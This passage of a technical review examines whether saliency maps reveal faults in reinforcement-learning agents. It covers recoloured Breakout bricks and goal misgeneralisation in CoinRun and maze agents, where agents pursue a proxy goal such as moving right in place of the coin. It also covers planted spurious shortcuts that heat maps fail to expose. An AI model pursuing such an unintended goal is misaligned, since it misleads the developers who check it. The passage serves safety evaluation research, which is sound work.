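The experiment can take little work. In the Amidar study, a count over 1,000 frames cast doubt on the object-masking version of the explanation about enemies before anyone had moved an enemy. Where a developer can't edit the environment's state, Atrey and colleagues suggest editing the image by hand, for example by redrawing the bricks in a new position. This is slower and risks creating images that the environment would never produce. A robot developer can often do something simpler and put a glove or a dummy hand in the bin.

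The recommendation affects worrying and reassuring maps differently. A worrying map, with heat on the parcel counter, can prompt the developer to run a test that might not have occurred to anyone, so it is useful even if the policy passes. Heat on the hand is reassuring, but it suggests a hypothesis the developer needed to test anyway, because stopping for hands is the main safety requirement. If the developer skips that test because of the map, the map has made the check worse.

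### How far the results extend

The experiments cover two simple games and one type of agent, which the researchers say they chose arbitrarily. Two agents trained with the same algorithm can have different habits, as the two PPO agents in Breakout did, so an explanation that fails for one agent may still hold for another. The Breakout experiment shows that a map like the one Greydanus and colleagues used is not enough to establish their claim. They may still have been right about their own agent, which also had a memory that Atrey and colleagues' agent lacked.

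The three saliency methods did not include Grad-CAM, which might have given different numbers because it explains one action at a time and has a coarser grid. But it would still be difficult to infer a strategy from a hot region, because a Grad-CAM hot spot on the tunnel would not show whether the agent responded to the gap or to that part of the screen.

A better saliency method might have improved the results of some of the tests. Puri, Verma and colleagues argue in *Explain Your Move* (2019) that earlier perturbation methods often highlight regions irrelevant to the action the agent takes. Their alternative, SARFA, gives less weight to features that mainly affect other actions. They evaluated it with examples from chess, Go and Atari, and with human studies and automated tests in chess. Those tests measure whether the map picks out the features relevant to a move, not whether a person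 can infer a general strategy from it.

Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues relied on manual inspection of saliency maps both to form their hypotheses and to check them. This objection is fair for Breakout, where the evidence is a set of pictures, but less fair for Amidar, where Atrey and colleagues measured saliency and reward. Even there, they chose the hypotheses by eye. Huber and colleagues responded by measuring how well the maps match an agent's outputs, but did not repeat the experiments on game state.

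Other researchers have cited the study as a warning. Saulières refers readers to it for a detailed analysis of saliency maps in reinforcement learning, and notes that most experiments with these maps have used Atari games. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites the study's call for interventions and combines saliency measurements with behavioural tests.

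## Saliency totals that matched a weakness in Breakout agents

The best recent evidence that saliency can expose a real weakness comes from agents that play Breakout. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (first released in November 2025, revised version published in 2026), Charlotte Beylier and colleagues measured how much saliency fell on the bricks, then recoloured the bricks and had the agents play again. The agents with the most saliency on the bricks lost nearly all their reward, while the others lost almost none. The study was partly a response to the criticism by Atrey and colleagues.

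### Adding up saliency by object

Beylier and colleagues label the objects in 50 frames and add up the saliency on each object, instead of interpreting pictures one at a time. In Breakout the objects are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score. Every frame must contain all four, without overlaps.

Their main saliency method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels:

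$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $q_{ij}$ is the contribution it received from unit $i$ in the previous layer. For the Atari and Pong agents, the researchers used a version that counts only positive contributions. Suppose a unit in the warehouse policy has relevance 10 and receives contributions of 3 from the hand, 1 from a parcel and −2 from the conveyor belt. This version would assign 7.5 to the hand, 2.5 to the parcel and nothing to the belt. Like the final ReLU in Grad-CAM, ignoring negative contributions can hide evidence against an action.

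The researchers apply LRP twice. The first pass finds the units in the last hidden layer that together account for 90% of the relevance, and the second traces each of those units back to the pixels. The total for an object $o$ is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of frames, $S$ is the set of selected units, $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, and $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of the object's pixels to unit $k$. The results appear as shares, so 60% for the bricks means 60% of the relevance on all the labelled objects.

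The researchers recalculate the shares throughout training on the same frames, so any change must come from the network's weights. This partly addresses the concern that a saliency method is only detecting edges. They also compare agents trained in different ways. A method that favours large objects will tend to do so for every agent, so a difference between two agents is easier to trust than either share alone. The researchers then repeat the main measurements with other saliency methods and test the agents' behaviour.

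### Recoloured bricks

For Breakout, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. A2C and PPO adjust action probabilities directly. DQN estimates the return from each action and selects the action with the highest estimate. QR-DQN does the same but estimates a range of possible returns for each action.

Early in training, saliency shifted from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle in all four algorithms, before the agents were playing noticeably better. Later, the bricks' share of saliency rose to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO.

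The researchers then recoloured the bricks and ran each agent for ten episodes. As a control, they recoloured the score display together with the wall above the bricks.

| Algorithm | Usual score | Bricks' share of relevance | Effect of recolouring the bricks | Effect of recolouring the score and wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | About 200 | About 60% | Lost nearly all reward | None measurable |
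| QR-DQN | About 400 | About 60% | Lost nearly all reward | None measurable |
| A2C | About 400 | About 20% | Almost none | None measurable |
| PPO | About 400 | About 20% | Almost none | None measurable |

QR-DQN is the most useful case for a safety check because it usually scored as well as A2C and PPO, so a developer comparing scores would have had no reason to suspect a weakness. Recolouring the bricks was also a clean counterfactual test, because it left their shape, their position and the best way to play unchanged.

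A follow-up experiment makes the link between the bricks' share of saliency and the weakness more convincing, because it changes one setting within an algorithm, whereas A2C and DQN differ in many ways. Unlike A2C and PPO, DQN and QR-DQN store past moments of play in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Beylier and colleagues suspected that this gave rare arrangements of bricks too much influence, so they trained agents with buffers that held between 100 and a million moments. The bricks' share rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and each result is an average over only three agents.

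The researchers repeated the saliency measurements with plain gradients, a perturbation method and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of a frame. All three gave the bricks a large share of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN. But SmoothGrad also gave them a larger share in A2C and PPO than the other methods did, perhaps because saliency from the ball or score spilled into the brick area. A developer who used only SmoothGrad might have raised a false alarm about those agents.

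The shares also differed clearly between the four algorithms in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. But the recolouring tests covered only Breakout, so we don't know whether the differences in the other games correspond to weaknesses.

### Pong with two balls

Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong to see how rewards affect saliency. The first has one ball, and the second adds a distractor ball that earns nothing. In the third, the agent gains a point each time it hits the extra ball and loses one each time it misses, while the original ball earns a point only when it gets past the opponent.

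The researchers trained 50 A2C agents on each version. With the distractor, most of the saliency on the balls fell on the original ball, but some stayed on the distractor. When the extra ball earned points, it received more saliency than the original.

Twenty agents from each version then took a behavioural test of 100 trials with both balls in play. The balls left the centre in opposite vertical directions, so an agent had to choose which to hit first. Agents interacted most with the ball that had received the most saliency, and those trained with the distractor still sometimes interacted with it.

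The behavioural test was needed because saliency on the distractor could have been harmless. The distractor mirrors the original ball at the start of a rally, so an agent could use it to work out where the original was. The test showed that the agents did interact with the distractor. The researchers also trained agents with the balls' colours swapped, and the saliency followed each ball's role rather than its colour. They also cite this as evidence about the agents' choices, but the appendix reports only the effect of the swap on saliency.

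### Buttons that moved

In the third case study, a simulated arm driven by muscles has to press the correct button in response to a screen. Its policy receives camera images and proprioception (readings of the arm's own joints and forces). Agents trained with PPO gave more relevance to proprioception than to vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned where to reach without looking at the buttons, since the buttons never moved.

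They therefore trained new agents while shifting the buttons randomly by 10 cm. With ten agents in each group, the agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more relevance (p = 0.009). Plain gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant at the 1% level.

Beylier and colleagues take this as support for their suspicion that the original agents had overfitted, but they don't report the direct test, which would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones. The new agents also averaged only −4.5 points, compared with 76.4 for the originals, which the researchers attribute to the harder task. The extra saliency on the buttons therefore came from agents that had mostly failed to learn the task, and a developer who chose between the two groups by their saliency would have picked the worse one.

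The Breakout result is stronger because the same agents played with the original and the recoloured bricks. The equivalent warehouse test would be to run the policy the developer intends to deploy with the bin moved, rather than train another policy with a moving bin and compare the two policies' heat maps.

### Was the prediction fixed in advance?

A match between saliency and behaviour is more convincing if the researchers committed to a prediction before running the test. Beylier and colleagues describe the bricks as a feature that DQN and QR-DQN attended to heavily, which suggests that they measured saliency first. But they don't describe a prediction recorded in advance, or say how much reward an agent with a 60% share should lose.

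*Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024), an earlier paper on the same Pong games, did predict that behaviour towards the second ball would differ between versions, because only one version rewards it. That prediction came from the rewards, so it can't show that saliency predicts behaviour.

The Breakout shares also suggest that recolouring the ball or the paddle could harm A2C and PPO, though the researchers did not report testing this. If about 20% of the relevance for these agents was on the bricks, the other 80% was on the ball, the paddle and the score, and recolouring the score did no harm.

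A separate experiment makes that test seem worthwhile. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a PPO agent trained on ordinary Breakout and then tested with 25 combinations of brick and paddle colours. It averaged between 11 and 15 over 30 episodes for each combination, while random play scored about 1. The paper gives no score for this agent with the original colours, but cites an average of 404 for PPO agents in a public benchmark.

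This seems to conflict with the finding that PPO agents were robust. The new paddle colour may explain the low scores, or the two sets of PPO agents may have learned to rely on different things. Either way, a developer can't assume that a PPO agent will cope with new colours just because Beylier and colleagues' agents coped with recoloured bricks.

### Features that nobody labelled

The method can only assign a share to an object that someone has labelled. Beylier and colleagues count the wall in Breakout among the features that agents did not attend to, but it was not one of the four labelled objects, so the published shares contain no figure for it. The 2024 paper did label the walls in Pong.

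The shares also leave out the background, which can hold most of the saliency. In the Pong experiments, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the perturbation method each put more than 60% of it there. LRP put more on the objects. The researchers treat this as a reason to prefer LRP, but a map that fits the objects neatly isn't necessarily accurate. If a warehouse policy relied on a shadow on the floor, a total that covered only hands, parcels and the belt would miss that reliance.

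Requiring every object to be visible, with no overlaps, would also exclude frames in which a parcel partly covers the worker's hand, and those may be the most dangerous moments. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on predefined labels and may obscure relationships such as distances and speeds. They suggest using software to find objects automatically. This would save labour, but someone would still have to decide what counts as an object.

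Even with perfect labels, saliency totals from ordinary frames cannot include objects that never appear in those frames. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained a Breakout agent with A3C, a close relative of A2C, until it scored 302. They then added background shapes that the ordinary game does not have, without changing the rules. The score fell to 3 with a rectangle the size of a brick, to 2 with green lines, and to 0 with either a moving square or diagonal lines.

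A low saliency share for the bricks is therefore reassuring only about changes to the bricks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* also evaluates PPO, along with other algorithms, on 32 modified tasks from 17 Atari games, and every algorithm performed worse overall.

### Setting a threshold for "safe"

The percentage of relevance on a suspicious feature depends on choices that have nothing to do with the policy, such as which objects the developer labels. A fixed cutoff, such as rejecting any policy with more than 40% on that feature, is therefore unreliable, even though it would separate the Breakout agents. Suppose a warehouse policy has 30 units of relevance on an orange glove, 20 on the parcels and 50 on the conveyor belt. The glove's share is 30%. If the developer doesn't label the belt, the share rises to 60%, although the policy is the same.

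An object's size also affects its share of the saliency. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball's share was much larger even before the agent had learned anything. The number of frames also affected the values, but the overall pattern stayed similar.

The meaning of a high share also depends on the feature. A developer would want a high share for hands, but Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that the shares alone "cannot establish whether attended features are functionally used by the policy".

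Setting a threshold would require many policies whose responses to a particular change were already known. The replay-buffer experiment is a small step towards this for recoloured bricks in Breakout. For the warehouse robot, the developer would need to train a range of policies, test each one with changed gloves and record which arms failed to stop. It would be much easier to run that test on just the policy awaiting deployment.

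Saliency totals are more useful for deciding what to test first. Breakout had only four labelled objects, so the researchers could have found the weakness without saliency by recolouring each one in turn. A physical robot may have hundreds of features to vary, and each trial takes time, so a ranked list could save a lot of work, provided that the developer doesn't treat a low rank as a pass.

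## CoinRun and maze agents that learned the wrong goal

The Breakout agents that relied on the bricks lost nearly all their reward when the bricks changed colour, so anyone watching the score would have noticed. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to notice because the policy stays competent under distribution shift but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. For example, a warehouse arm might still carry every parcel smoothly, but to the place where the conveyor belt used to stand.

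The best-known example is from the video game CoinRun. It is useful for judging heat maps because researchers had published detailed maps of a CoinRun agent before anyone found out that the agent ignored the coin.

### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching deadly obstacles or enemies. The coin is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents perform on new levels. A program generates the levels, so a developer can always test an agent on levels it has never played.

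In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, then tested them on new levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers say that an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour. They do not assume that the network explicitly represents the goal.

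In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. The paper's baseline was 55.5%, so the agent probably ran into many of those coins on its way to the end of the level. A second agent, which kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no reward information there, collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

A success rate alone can't show that an agent has the wrong goal, because an agent that seeks coins clumsily could score the same. Koch and colleagues therefore counted failures where the agent died or got stuck separately from those where it missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

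### Moving a few coins during training

An obvious remedy is to move the coin in some of the training levels, but this gives the agent only a small incentive to change. Suppose that a share $p$ of levels has a moved coin, and that an agent that always runs to the end happens to collect a fraction $q$ of those coins. If it never dies, it succeeds in this share of all levels:

$$1 - p + pq$$

With $p$ at 2% and $q$ at 55%, the agent succeeds in 99.1% of levels. Learning to seek the coin would add less than one percentage point, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

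Even so, when Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time, the agents ran past it less often as that share rose. A reader commenting on a forum post about the same experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), noticed that 2% was enough to cut this failure to about a third, but that the agents died or got stuck more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere in the level.

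Agents can still learn the wrong goal when their training levels vary randomly, as they did in the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Such training maximises the average return, which gives little weight to rare levels. The paper proposes minimising the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy earns. In the example above, the agent that runs to the end falls short by 0.9 percentage points on average, but by 45 points on levels with a moved coin. Regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy.

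### Tools that showed what a CoinRun agent detects

In 2020, the year before these experiments, another research team published tools for looking inside a CoinRun agent that failed about one level in 200. The agent's network produced action probabilities and a value estimate, which in CoinRun is roughly the chance of collecting the coin.

Most saliency maps trace an output back to the pixels. The team traced the value estimate back to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they found that the network had picked out whole objects. They used integrated gradients:

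$$\text{attribution} = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x)) \, d\alpha$$

$A(x)$ is the layer's activations on image $x$, $F$ is the part of the network that turns those activations into a value estimate, and $\odot$ is a position-by-position product. The scores add up to the actual value estimate minus the estimate with all the activations at zero.

The team then grouped the layer's 32 channels into a few features, using a technique that approximates a large table of numbers with a small set of patterns. To name each feature, they looked at the image patches that activated it most. The features included coins, buzzsaws (an obstacle) and enemies moving left.

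Names chosen from example patches can be wrong, so the team tested two of the features by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to a feature, the edit multiplies the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes $v$ and leaves every direction at right angles to it unchanged. If the buzzsaw feature really is how the agent detects buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into them and otherwise play as before. The team tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

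| Version of the agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits caused the predicted failures. Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent failed because of buzzsaws about 34 times as often, and its other failures hardly changed. The other edit also caused some collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

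The edits did not make the agent completely blind to buzzsaws. When the team left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

Like the counterfactual tests on Atari agents, the edits tested a falsifiable prediction, but they changed the network instead of the game.

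### What the published maps showed about the coin

On ordinary levels, the tools indicated that the coin raised the agent's value estimate. A reviewer checking whether the agent had learned to seek coins would have found this reassuring. jbkjr and Langosco later ran the same published agent on levels where the coin had been moved. The agent ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it, and continued to the end of the level.

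The maps therefore existed before the behavioural test, but they did not lead anyone to the fault. The 2020 team had noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, but only as a possible reason why some scores had an unexpected sign. Theoretical work on how a learned goal could differ from the intended one inspired Koch and colleagues to look for the fault.

The 2020 team did not report removing the coin feature. Doing so might have exposed the fault without moving any coins. If the agent had finished just as many levels after losing most of its ability to detect coins, it could not have been relying on them much.

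Once they knew about the fault, jbkjr and Langosco applied the tools to levels where the coin had been moved. The coin generally no longer received positive value. One of the tools' developers commented that this result was harder to interpret than it seemed. The coin's position was not the only change, because the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game without the grey squares that show the agent its speed. The researchers had also regrouped the features using the new levels, which might have left out a coin feature that still had some influence. The developer nevertheless had no doubt that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin.

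### The wall and the habit of moving right

These maps explained the critic's value estimate, but the actor chooses the actions. Koch and colleagues examined the actor and critic separately in their own agent. They compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps of the value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

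A developer who saw those maps might reasonably conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. To test this, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's value estimate was typically highest just before it. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to keep moving right. The maps correctly suggested that the coin was not the goal, but they would still have misled the developer about what the agent would do.

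Each test separates goals that look the same in training:

| If the agent has learned to | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin moved | End wall that lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Reaches the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Reaches the coin | Runs past the coin to the wall | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Reaches the coin | Runs past the coin to the wall | Goes through the wall |

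The agent's behaviour matched the last row. All three goals lead to the same result in ordinary levels, so testing on more of those levels could not have revealed the fault, even if every level was new to the agent.

Heat maps of ordinary levels have a similar limitation. Let $c$ be 1 when the coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and let $e$ be the same for the end wall. Suppose that the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, and that the network calculates the rise as

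$$w_c c + w_e e$$

Since $c$ and $e$ are always equal in training, the network can learn any weights that add up to 2. It could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, it makes the same estimates on every training level.

An accurate map could show which weights a network had learned, but only for scenes that contain both objects. The network may not recognise a coin anywhere else. On ordinary levels, the 2020 tools found one feature that clearly detected coins. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins, they found coins in several features, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. A habit of moving right is even harder to find on a map, because it need not depend on any particular object.

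For the same reason, more heat maps from the warehouse test rig would not separate the hand from the orange glove.

### A maze agent that detects the cheese and still ignores it

Koch and colleagues found a similar fault in agents that navigate mazes to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and the agents still went there when it was somewhere else. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests with keys. Agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, although half of them were useless.

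*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two paths, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was nearby.

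About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 that seemed to track the cheese. To check whether the agent used them, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. The agent's preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent to a chosen part of the maze.

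Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably also detects cheese in ways the researchers did not find. A picture of these channels would mislead viewers about the agent's goal. The channels track the cheese and the agent uses them, but it still failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drew saliency maps for a maze agent they already knew had learned the wrong goal. In one maze, the map highlighted the top-right region strongly and the cheese barely, while the agent gave a 69% probability to moving right. That map could have prompted a useful test. In another maze, they report strong saliency near the cheese even though the agent moved away from it, but they also describe the cheese's saliency as minimal, so this example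 is weak evidence either way. The examples come from a handful of mazes and can't show how often a map would have revealed the fault to someone who didn't already know about it.

### Different goals from different random seeds

Two agents trained in exactly the same way can learn different goals. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently went to the yellow star, which suggested that it had learned to pursue colour more than shape.

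Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version of this experiment in which the goal was a yellow line. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

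Most of these agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, as expected. But when the researchers made the line green, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Most remained good at navigating the maze, so a developer who measured only how quickly they reached an object would have seen little difference.

The explanation is that the network receives a camera image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line in the green grid would also follow a green line. One that used the red grid would go for the yellow gem, because a green line does not appear in that grid. The training task did not favour either grid, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

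In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Some agents whose choices this preference doesn't explain may have learned something about shape.

A standard heat map would hide the difference between the grids because it gives each pixel a single score. For example, Koch and colleagues averaged their CoinRun gradient maps over the three colour channels. Such maps could highlight the yellow line equally for an agent that used red and one that used green. Separate maps for each channel might show the difference, but a developer would need to suspect a colour problem to know what to look for.

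Rare exceptions make it risky to apply one agent's results to another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the warehouse developer retrains the policy with a new seed, the earlier behavioural tests no longer show what the new policy will do.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

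In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goals agents would pursue in new situations. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some learned one goal, while others learned a second goal after the first. The researchers then tested every agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, for 100 episodes per environment.

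For the 108 agents that had trained without distracting objects, they gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the agent's choice between objects $A$ and $B$ as

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. These predictions were correct for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between two objects. A developer who has tested a policy on some combinations of features may be able to predict its behaviour on others, although about one prediction in ten was wrong here.

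Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of what Koch and colleagues' experiment had suggested. The studies used different networks and objects, so it is not safe to assume that either result holds for a new policy.

Agents that learned to seek one object and then another also kept valuing features of the first, even when those features were not part of the second goal. In the warehouse, a policy that first learned to stop for orange gloves might still respond to orange after further training with bare hands. It would therefore be worth including an orange parcel in the tests, whatever the heat maps highlighted.

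Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It simulates how ten numbers representing what the agent values change during training. Although they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But they trained each agent with only one random seed and used the same network design for all of them. The model may therefore help a developer choose which goals to test for, but it can't rule out an unusual goal in the particular policy they plan to deploy.

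## Searching for a shortcut that nobody suspects

Researchers exposed the CoinRun fault by moving the coin, because they already suspected that an agent might learn some other goal. A developer who receives a finished policy may have no such suspicion. An engineer who has never thought about glove colour won't put an orange parcel in the bin, and may hope that a heat map will reveal the problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can do this. (Adebayo also led the study that drew heat maps from networks with random weights.)

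### Planting a tag, stripes or a blur

The researchers trained image classifiers on hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, they added the same signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital's text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

The blur is the hardest to spot because it is not an object. A similar blur could appear in the warehouse if the overhead camera refocused on any hand that came close, leaving the bin behind it out of focus. A policy could then learn to stop whenever the bin is blurred, and nobody looking at the images would think of the blur as a separate feature.

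To confirm that a network relied on the signal, the researchers took images that it did not assign to the affected class, added the signal and counted how often the prediction switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big(\text{predicts class } j \text{ with the signal} \;\big|\; \text{predicts another class without it}\big)$$

They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. This is a counterfactual test, so it identified the faulty networks by their behaviour, not by heat maps.

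They then drew heat maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. They also tried two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation (TCAV) measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that the user defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

### Detection with and without the signal in view

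The researchers compared heat maps using SSIM, the similarity measure from the random-weights tests. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For a faulty network given an image containing the signal, the correct map would highlight only the signal. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored close to the plain gradient.

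| Comparison | Desired score | Tag, gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut: faulty network's map of an image with the signal, against the correct map | High | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern: faulty and sound networks' maps of an image without the signal | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
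| False alarm: faulty and sound networks' maps of an image with the signal | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps of a faulty network usually highlighted the tag if it was in the image. They were much worse at showing the blur. Their similarity to the correct map for the blur was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all three datasets and all four methods, so a developer who suspected the blur and drew the right maps could still have missed it.

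The cause-for-concern score covers the case where a reviewer doesn't know about the shortcut and has only ordinary images. If the faulty network's maps look like a sound network's, nothing will alert the reviewer. Guided backpropagation did badly on this test: for the tag shortcut, the two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably revealed an unknown shortcut.

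The other three methods' scores are harder to interpret. On the researchers' scale, 0.37 is weak similarity, which suggests that the faulty network's maps did look different. But two sound networks with different random seeds might also produce different maps, and the paper gives no score for that comparison. A reviewer also normally has no sound copy of the network to compare with, so even a large difference between the maps would be of little use.

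The other kinds of explanation had a similar limitation. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. If they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the scores did not show that the network relied on a tag. Training-point ranking helped only if someone chose a test image containing the signal.

Software that divides an image into objects did not solve the problem either. It picked out the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. The proposal to find objects automatically when adding up saliency in Atari games could fail in the same way, because the software may never pick out the feature that matters.

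For confirming a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise drawing maps of the output it favours, using images that contain it. In the warehouse, that means mapping the "stop" score for an image with something orange in it. A developer can do this only if they have already thought of orange as a possible shortcut.

### False alarms on sound networks

A heat map can also highlight a shortcut that the network does not use. The researchers gave tagged images to networks that did not use the tag, then compared their heat maps with a map highlighting only the tag, which would be correct for a network that relied on it. The similarity should have been low, but it was above 0.4 for every method and dataset.

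The dog photographs gave the most worrying result. With plain gradients, the sound networks' maps scored 0.76 for similarity to a map of the tag alone, while the faulty networks' maps scored 0.71. For the other three methods, the faulty networks scored higher, but by no more than 0.07. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had little reason to think the network relied on it. The similarity measure, SSIM, may have raised all these scores, because it gives credit for matching blank areas and a map of the tag alone is mostly blank.

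The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). The researchers warned only some participants about the possible shortcuts. Unwarned participants gave a faulty network a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Among warned participants, the median with SmoothGrad was still 3. Only concept activation combined with the warning lowered the median to 2.

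### Can software find clues that people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They constructed a perfect heat map, which highlights a planted stripe exactly when it should, and compared it with a map of pure noise. On the known-shortcut measure, the perfect map scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found that the SSIM score for two random images is almost zero, so what a score means evidently depends on the images and the settings.

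Their alternative is to train a second network, a detector, to look at an explanation and decide whether it came from a faulty or a sound network. The idea comes from information theory. If the detector is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{faulty}}, P_{\text{sound}})$$

where $P_{\text{faulty}}$ and $P_{\text{sound}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two groups, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how far apart they are. If the distributions are identical, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 and the detector can only guess. If they never overlap, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 1 and the detector never needs to be wrong. Real detectors are not good enough for the equation to hold, so the researchers use the detector's accuracy as the score, and 50% means guessing.

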